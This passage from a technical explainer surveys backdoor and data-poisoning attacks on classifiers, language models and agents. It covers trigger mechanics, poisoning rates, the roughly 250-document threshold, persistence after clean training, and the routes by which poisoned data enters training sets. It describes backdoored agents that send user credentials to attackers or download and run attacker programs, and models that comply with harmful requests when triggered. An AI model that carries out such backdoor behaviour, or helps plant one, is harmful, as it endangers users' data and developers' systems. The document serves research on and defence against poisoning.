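Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows why one model can meet both conditions. Take the spam filter from the invented example, where the attacker's trigger is the phrase "blue harvest". The filter computes the probability $p$ that an email is legitimate:

$$p=\sigma(ws+vt),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is $1$ if the rest of the email reads like legitimate mail and $-1$ if it reads like spam. The trigger feature $t$ is $1$ if the email contains the phrase and $0$ otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and $v$. With the label $y=1$ for legitimate mail and $y=0$ for spam, the usual loss is $\ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its gradients are

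$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,s,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=(p-y)\,t$$

No clean email contains the phrase, so $t=0$ and the gradient on $v$ is zero for each one. Clean data therefore can't change $v$, however much of it there is. Suppose $v$ starts at 0 and training has brought $w$ to 4. The filter then gives ordinary spam a 1.8% probability of being legitimate.

The attacker now adds 100 spam emails that contain the phrase and are labeled "legitimate", so the training set holds 9,900 clean emails and 100 poisoned ones. For each poisoned email, $s=-1$, $t=1$ and $y=1$. The gradient on $v$ is $\sigma(v-4)-1$, which is always negative, so every training step raises $v$.

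| Value of $v$ | Probability "legitimate", ordinary spam | Probability "legitimate", spam with the phrase | Gradient on $v$ from each poisoned email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | −0.98 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% | −0.50 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 98.2% | −0.02 |

The table holds $w$ at 4, but the poisoned emails also pull on $w$ because they look like spam and carry the wrong label. At the start, their combined pull is about 98 downwards. Even if every clean email looks like what it is, the clean emails' combined pull is about 178 upwards, so $w$ doesn't fall. The poisoned emails' pull fades as $v$ grows, because the phrase helps the filter match their wrong labels. Stealth depends on $w$, and the response depends on $v$, which only the poisoned examples set.

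*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen direction in the input space will work as a trigger against a linear classifier with more parameters than its task needs. The attacker therefore does not need to know which inputs can occur.

A deep network has no ready-made feature for the trigger, so training has to form a detector from the network's neurons. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues tested whether this happens.

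### BadNets

Gu and colleagues consider a customer who sends a network's design to an outside company, which trains the network and returns its parameters. The customer then checks its accuracy on private test data. The company is the attacker, and it can alter the training settings and even the parameters. This makes it more powerful than someone who can only poison data, although the main experiments work by adding poisoned images. If the company could change the design, it could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the normal network's output. Because it has to use the customer's design, the researchers asked whether ordinary training could make a single network perform its normal task and also respond to the trigger.

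The researchers first tested the attack on images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. The pixel thus corresponds to $t$ in the spam filter. They tried all 90 ways of making the model mislabel one digit as another. With the single pixel, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

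In another version, the network was trained to add one to any digit that carried the trigger, and it did so for more than 99% of images, so the response can depend on the input. The researchers report that the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards. In some runs they also had to change the step size or a similar training setting, which an attacker who can only supply data cannot do.

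One backdoor experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

| Sticker | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker classified as "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
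| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy on speed-limit signs falls by 4 to 12 points. A customer might have noticed this drop by comparing the network with a clean one, but would not have noticed it by checking only that average accuracy is high enough. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

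The first layer of the digit network contained filters that responded only to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) were active only when the sticker was present. These filters and neurons are much like the trigger feature in the logistic regression, except that they formed during training.

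### Fewer examples and a weaker attacker

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker with much less power. He can add a few labelled photographs to a face recognition system's training set, but he knows neither the network's design nor the other photographs. The researchers have in mind an insider, such as a member of a data collection team, who wants the system to open a door for him by mistaking him for a colleague with more access.

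The trigger was a pair of glasses that anyone could wear. To make it hard to see in the training set, the researchers blended it faintly into photographs of other people. If $k$ is the picture of the glasses and $x$ the photograph, the pixels the glasses cover become

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for the poisoned photographs and to 1 when the attacker used the backdoor. The training data came from about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate above 90%, while clean accuracy stayed close to the clean network's 97.8%. With large black-framed glasses, 57 photographs gave a success rate of only 7%, and the attacker needed about ten times as many. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

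Fifty-seven photographs in 600,000 is a poisoning rate of about 0.01%. But the dataset averages fewer than 470 photographs per person, so the poisoned ones could easily make up more than a tenth of those labelled with the target's name.

The paper also reports a 100% success rate with only five poisoned photographs. In that attack, the key is a photograph of one face, and the system learns to give that face someone else's name. There is no separate trigger to put on other faces, so the attack is closer to targeted poisoning, and the result doesn't show how many examples a backdoor needs.

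Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses, worn by five people and photographed from five angles. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the five people to succeed from every angle. The other three did not succeed from every angle even with 200. Wearing a different pair of glasses never worked.

### Backdoors with correct labels

The poisoned images in both studies carry false labels, which a developer might use to find them. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 such images in a set of 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, and ranked the whole set by how badly the classifier did on each image. About 20 of the 300 worst-ranked images were poisoned. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes falsely labelled poison as often the easiest kind to detect.

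An attacker can avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but this barely works. When Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one class.

In the spam filter, a legitimate email with the phrase has $s=1$, $t=1$ and $y=1$, so with $w=4$ and $v=0$ its gradient on $v$ is $\sigma(4)-1$, or −0.018. That is one fifty-fifth of the gradient from a falsely labelled spam email. The gradient is small because the filter already classifies the legitimate email correctly without the phrase, so the phrase can reduce almost no error.

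The researchers therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. Their better method alters the pixels as an adversarial example does, but limits the changes so that the correct label still looks plausible to a person. With 75 such images, the success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes. A less visible version needed 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. It places a faint trigger in all four corners so that cropping and mirroring don't remove it. Accuracy on clean images was unaffected. The trained model had a high loss on the poisoned images when the trigger was removed, so it was relying on the trigger to classify them.

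Backdoors are harder to plant when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. On the same dataset, about 75 falsely labelled images were enough for a very effective attack. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label backdoors in the wider literature also need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often. However, *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label backdoor that requires poisoning only 0.05% of the training set, by an attacker who has seen only representative examples of the target class.

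### Triggers and responses in language models

In text, a trigger can be almost any property of what the user writes. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or grammatical structure. To apply an implicit trigger, $T$ has to rewrite the whole sentence, and the result contains no odd word that a filter could detect.

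The response changes more. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes text, so there may be no single $y_t$. The responses that *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists include complying with any harmful request that contains the trigger, slanting the sentiment of an answer, and writing code that an attacker can exploit. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes such a response as a map $\pi$ that turns the desired output $y$ into the attacker's version $\pi(y)$. For a coding model, $\pi(y)$ might be the correct program with one security check missing. The response condition then becomes

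$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f_b(T(x))\in A(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of outputs that count as a success for input $x$. The experimenters have to decide what belongs in $A(x)$, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

It is also hard to predict how closely an input has to match the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a model on a trigger that cites a section of an internet standard, then tested 42 prefixes, including the trigger. The results pointed to a narrower pattern than expected and contradicted the initial hypothesis that any technical authority followed by a section number would activate the backdoor.

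In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues report a backdoor whose response never appeared in the training data. They trained a model only on the Terminator's good behaviour in the sequels, where he is a hero. The model turned bad when told that the year was 1984, when the original film came out with him as the villain. It apparently filled in the response from what it had already learned about the films, so a developer who searched the training set for examples of bad behaviour would find none. In the spam filter case, the attacker has to supply examples of the behaviour he wants.

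A trigger can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave badly only in certain contexts because of something they learned incidentally from their training data. These models may have both a trigger and a hidden response even though nobody intended to create a backdoor.

The spam filter is also misleading because its trigger has a weight of its own, which may not be true of a trigger in a language model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with triggers, planted in pre-training, that make them switch language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in normal use. The Jaccard index, which is the number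 of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that the lists shared three to six heads. The trigger apparently works through components that the model already uses to choose its language.

### Backdoors that act

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output, for example by opening web pages or running commands. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says that for agents, the threat has expanded from manipulated outputs to manipulated actions. The trigger can also appear in more places. *AGENTQ* (2026) mentions attacks that place it in the user's request, the agent's observations, or its intermediate reasoning. If the trigger is in an observation, such as a web page the agent opens, the attacker doesn't need to communicate with the agent directly.

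An agent can also act harmfully while producing the right result. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an attack that makes the agent use a particular unsafe tool but still give the correct final answer, so checking answers would not expose the attack.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) fine-tuned agents for customer service and for web browsing. The trigger was harmless-looking text in something the agent observed, and the response was a tool call that sent the user's information to the attacker's server. In the customer service task, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect. The attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 poisoned examples and 97% of the time with 100.

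The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their task success did not reveal the backdoor. This depended on the hidden response fitting the task. When the researchers instead made the triggered agent go to a website the attacker chose, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which its user would soon notice. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, also found that many attacks leave task accuracy high.

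Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data, while Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pre-training text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the text, and turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor's hidden response was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

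The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. With the better design of poisoned document, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time with the file path and 10.5% with the rare characters. The file-path backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned text. On benchmarks without the trigger, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones.

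These success rates favor the attacker because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If a single try succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^{32}$, which reaches 92.7% when $q$ is about 8%. The single-try rate may be much higher, but the 92.7% alone doesn't establish that. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

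### Further training

If the owner of the backdoored spam filter keeps training it on clean data, the backdoor stays as strong as before, because none of the new examples contains the trigger and the gradient on $v$ is still zero. In a real network, further training changes weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks, so it might weaken the backdoor by accident.

Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor weakened but persisted when they reused part of the network for a new task. They took a backdoored network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network built in the same way from a clean American one, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore reduced accuracy by 13 points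 instead of 2.5, but the 13-point drop was far smaller than the damage it did on American signs. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches a version in which the researchers also multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20, which is model poisoning.

Boisvert and colleagues saw much less weakening. After further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for customer service and 100% for web browsing. These agents had been very heavily poisoned, at 50% and 25% of their original fine-tuning data. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a customer service agent whose fine-tuning data was 5% poisoned. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, and its attack success rate stayed above 99%. No training task contained the trigger, and the reward depended only on completing the task, so the training never penalised the hidden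 response.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, clean training made the backdoor usable. The backdoor's success rate was low right after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger was then 92%. The rate stayed at that level after two more stages of clean training.

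Some backdoors also survive safety training, in which developers train a model specifically to stop behaving harmfully.

### Adversarial examples, targeted poisoning and software backdoors

If a classifier misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, the cause could be an adversarial example or a backdoor. Showing the same sign to a model trained on clean data can help distinguish them. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that arises in normal training, so it may well fool the clean model too, whereas a backdoor trigger should have little effect on it. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, stickers lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, while the backdoored network's accuracy with stickers was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of that network's errors.

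An attacker making an adversarial example has to compute a pattern that happens to fool the network, whereas one planting a backdoor can choose the pattern freely, because the network learns to respond to it during training. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier attack on face recognition needed glasses made specially for each wearer, while their backdoor worked with glasses from a shop. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a defence against adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat it specially.

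The same comparison works for prompt injection. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was an injected instruction to leak data, which an agent might follow even without a backdoor. The customer service agent followed it 17% of the time before the poisoned fine-tuning and 100% afterwards, while the browsing agent's rate rose from 41% to 92%. Only these increases are due to the poisoning.

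In targeted poisoning, the attacker leaves the chosen inputs unaltered, whereas a backdoor normally requires the attacker to add a trigger. Hu and colleagues' file path doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because it occurs naturally and the attacker adds nothing. It still behaves like a trigger because the response is unrelated to the request in which the path appears. Whether it satisfies the stealth condition depends on whose inputs make up $D$. The path never occurs on most people's computers, but it may occur every day at the company in question, so a test on that company's own files could expose the backdoor.

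Chen and colleagues took the word "backdoor" from software, where it means malicious code that, for example, grants access to anyone who enters the attacker's password. A reviewer who reads the right lines can find that code. A poisoned model runs the same code as a clean one, and the backdoor is in the values of its parameters. The trigger is also less exact than a password. When real sunglasses were used as the trigger, they worked better from some angles and for some people than others.

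In an agent, a learned backdoor can lead to a software backdoor. The command that Hu and colleagues' agent issues downloads a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker can rewrite that program at any time without changing the model again.

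## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

Papers on backdoors usually report the poisoning rate, and that habit lends support to a reassuring argument about large models:

1. An attack works only if the attacker controls some fixed share of the training set.
2. Developers train larger models on more data.
3. An attacker therefore needs more poisoned data for a larger model, and for the largest models he needs more than he could realistically supply.

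The second premise, that larger models train on more data, is true. A common rule for using a computing budget well is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion. The conclusion follows from the premises, because a fixed share of a larger dataset contains more examples. The remaining question is whether the first premise, that an attack must poison a fixed share of the data, is true.

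Researchers who design attacks have often assumed that the share matters. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, calculated that an attacker would have to modify a million images in CLIP's training set to reach the poisoning rates that earlier attacks needed. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. They called this unrealistic and looked for attacks that needed far fewer images. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) still gives 1% or more as the typical rate for a reliable backdoor.

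An experiment on a training set of one size can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. If 500 poisoned images work in a set of 50,000, the attacker may have needed 1% of the set, or 500 images regardless of the set's size. To tell which, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

### 250 documents at every size

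Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for pre-training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, at 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half as much data and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

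Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the intended response because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text's tokens low probabilities, and a value of 100 corresponds roughly to a probability of 1% per token. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

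The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of 260 billion training tokens. The table gives the same calculation for each model size, and the number of poisoned documents an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the tokens, a share assumed in earlier work on pre-training.

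| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share with 100 documents (attack failed) | Share with 250 documents (attack succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

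No single threshold for the share of poisoned tokens fits these results, because poison failed at 0.0014% of the tokens in the smallest model but succeeded at about a ninth of that share in the largest. A threshold between 100 and 250 poisoned documents fits every row.

The models in the table differ in size as well as in the amount of training data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset a real dilution of the poison by clean text. The runs with half and twice the data help separate these effects because they kept model size fixed. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each run, although the amount of data varied only fourfold. Results did differ by model size. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly with 250 poisoned documents. Its perplexity rose by about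 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents, all four models ended close together.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second response, in which the model switches from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. They also inserted unbroken blocks of poisoned examples after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text (a batch is the group of examples used for one update). Four poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate at all three points.

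The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest.

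The title calls the number "near-constant" because the fine-tuning results do show a slight dependence on the size of the set. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers fitted the success rate $A$ to the number of poisoned examples $k$ and the size of the set $n$:

$$A=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/A)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. On this fit, increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit almost as well, so this one gives little evidence about sets far outside the range they tested. Their fit for Pythia did not depend on $n$.

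### What one poisoned example does

A simple calculation makes a fixed number less surprising. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies. Suppose a developer goes through the training set once, in batches of $B$ examples, with a fixed step size $\eta$. Each update uses the average gradient over the batch. If one example in the batch is poisoned and has gradient $g_p$, that example moves the parameters by

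$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{B}\,g_p$$

Adding clean data increases the number of training batches, but it does not weaken the update that each poisoned example makes to the model.

In the spam filter with the "blue harvest" trigger, the weight $v$ on the phrase starts at 0, and clean emails never change it. Suppose the learning rate is $\eta=3.2$, the batch size is $B=32$, and the other weight stays at 4. The first poisoned email raises $v$ by about 0.1. After 100 poisoned emails, each in a separate batch, $v$ is about 5.5, and the filter gives spam with the phrase an 82% probability of being legitimate. This probability is the same whether the training set has 10,000 emails, a poisoning rate of 1%, or a million, a rate of 0.01%.

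The share matters when clean examples affect the same parameter as the poisoned ones. In the cable model, the false price and the genuine prices all affect a single number, so adding a thousand genuine prices would bring that number back almost to 2. Clean examples also counteract attacks meant to lower accuracy, known as availability poisoning, and the ceiling that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for these attacks rises with the amount of poison relative to clean data. The first premise is therefore roughly right for availability poisoning. It fails for backdoors because clean data doesn't contain the trigger and so has little effect on how the model responds to it.

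A real network falls somewhere between the two, since a backdoor uses weights that other tasks also use. The experiments also differ from the illustration in some details. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5-turbo's step-size setting to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Smaller steps required more poison, as the formula suggests, but a plain sum of equal pushes would have required sixteen times as many examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch also made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the response, which the illustration does not explain.

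Theoretical work from 2026 keeps a role for the share. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron and ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an input, when a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. The strength $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate follows

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ (fixed features)}\qquad\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ (learned features)}$$

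If the share falls by a factor of 100, an attack needs a trigger ten times as strong on a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong on a model that learns its own features, as deep networks do. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the share fell by a factor of 22, so this theory would require a trigger about twice as strong. The researchers in the pre-training study used the same trigger throughout and did not see the attack weaken as the theory would predict. The theory could not have predicted a fixed number of poisoned examples, because it assumes training on the whole distribution of data, where only shares are defined.

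A larger share of poisoned examples doesn't always help the attacker. In the model analysed in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), raising the share strengthens what the model learns about a weak trigger but can weaken what it learns about a strong one.

### Experiments that leave the question open

Carlini and Terzis varied both the share and the number of poisoned examples in their targeted attack, but not independently. They trained CLIP-style models on two collections of captioned web images, of 3 million and 15 million examples. For each attack, they paired one chosen image with captions describing something else. Three such pairs among the 3 million made the model misclassify the image 40% of the time, and 15 pairs among the 15 million did so 20% of the time.

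The share is 0.0001% in both cases, so the success rates should be equal if only the share mattered, and 15 pairs should do better than three if only the number mattered. Instead, the success rate on the larger set was half that on the smaller one, which suggests some dilution by clean data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly reports that attacks succeed more often on a set of 1 million examples than on the set of 3 million. But the two collections that Carlini and Terzis used also contain different images and captions, so size may not be the only cause. Their models also went through the data 30 times, so three poisoned pairs meant 90 exposures.

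A plausible reason for dilution here is that the target image has no trigger, and clean photographs that resemble it push the model towards the right answer. Carlini and Terzis used only the 3-million set for their main backdoor experiment, so the number and share of poisoned images rose and fell together. About 300 images with a small patch, or 0.01%, gave a 50% success rate. They varied the amount of training data in separate backdoor tests.

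*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. According to Souly and colleagues, neither this study nor other work on the later stages of training had examined how an attack's success depends on the mix of clean and poisoned data. The 2023 result therefore doesn't show whether 100 examples would still be enough in a much larger training set.

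The 0.1% in the table comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They tested four attacks at that share, then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data. Three attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the models produce gibberish, another made them repeat the user's prompt, and the third made them prefer one product or false fact over its rival. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

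For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned data in tenfold steps to 0.0001%, and the effect was clear down to 0.001%. They describe this result as a share, but it fits a fixed number equally well, because every model saw the same amount of text and each step also cut the number of poisoned tokens tenfold. On 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The later study's threshold falls between these two figures, at 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The comparison is loose because the two teams wrote different kinds of poisoned document and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after fine-tuning.

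The study's attack on product preferences and facts has no trigger, and ordinary text about the same products or facts may contradict the poisoned examples. By the reasoning above, the share of poisoned examples should matter more for such attacks, but the study tested them only at a share of 0.1%.

### Harmful responses

Gibberish is easy to learn and does limited harm, so a threshold of 250 documents may not apply to more serious attacks. Anthropic acknowledges this, noting that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. The Llama experiment partly addresses this concern because its backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than the share.

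In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent with 4 billion parameters so that, whenever its instructions gave a date in 2026, it added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent added the command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

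The backdoor was never installed in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half the training set. Above about 1,000 poisoned examples, installation became common. It showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

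The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models sent the command in response to at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Clean examples apparently teach the agent when not to send the command, so an attacker can use too many poisoned examples as well as too few. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in this experiment, which makes it a weaker test of dilution than the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, where the range was hundredfold.

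The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the task. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750, while 100 were enough for Boisvert and colleagues to poison a customer service agent. The figure of 250 documents applies to one response in one training setup.

Small amounts of poison in pre-training data have so far had small effects when used to plant harmful actions. Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned agents ran a program from the attacker's server, tested smaller shares of poison on their largest model, using the rare-character trigger. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the agent issued the command to run the program at least once in 32 tries on 20% of prompts in this set of runs. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter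 model. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%. Every model in the study trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

The content of the documents made a larger difference. At the same 0.1% share, poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave a success rate of 3.2% on the largest model with the file-path trigger. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, gave 92.7%. Knowing the number or share of poisoned documents is therefore of little use without also knowing how well they are written.

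### Larger models and later training

The largest model in the pre-training study had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far bigger. The NIST taxonomy gives an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. In a training set that size, 250 documents would make up 0.000004% of the text. The main experiments covered a 22-fold increase in training data, and going to 11 trillion tokens would be a further 42-fold increase. If developers also use larger batches or smaller steps for such a model, each poisoned example will change its parameters less.

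Tests on smaller models suggest that attacks succeed more often as model size increases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same data, so the increase reflects size alone. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a clear increase with size only for the attack that repeats the user's prompt. These results are not direct evidence about the largest models, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

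Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the German response faded slowly as Pythia continued training on ordinary text. Fine-tuning aimed at the response worked much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and the same fine-tuning brought Pythia's close to zero. A developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but must know which behaviour to correct.

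That may explain why ordinary chatbot training removed one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks and left the others. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply. It contains little that would stop the model from writing gibberish after a strange string. The command that Hu and colleagues planted also survived training on clean data, so developers can't count on later training to remove earlier poisoning.

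If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to reach the model must place 2,500. Filtering therefore makes the attack harder, but no harder for a training set of 11 trillion tokens than for one of 12 billion.

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into a training set, not the number of poisoned examples needed, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make it longer. This may be a better reason for reassurance than the original argument, but it depends on how developers collect their data, and it does not grow stronger as models get larger.

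## How poisoned data reaches a training set

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it there through the sources from which the developer collects data.

### Who can write to the data

| Data | Who can write to it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, anyone who later buys its address, and people who post comments | Crawlers miss pages, and filters discard text |
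| Open encyclopedias | Anyone | Other editors undo bad changes |
| Public code repositories | Anyone can publish a project | Maintainers review changes to established projects |
| Labels and comparisons of answers | The contractors who produce them | A second person may check the work |
| User feedback | Any user | The developer decides what to train on |
| Bought or shared datasets | The publisher, and anyone who republishes an altered copy | The buyer's own checks |
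| Text generated by another model | Anyone who influenced that model or the text it rewrites | Rewriting removes some kinds of poison |
| The finished dataset | Employees and intruders with write access | Access controls and digital signatures |

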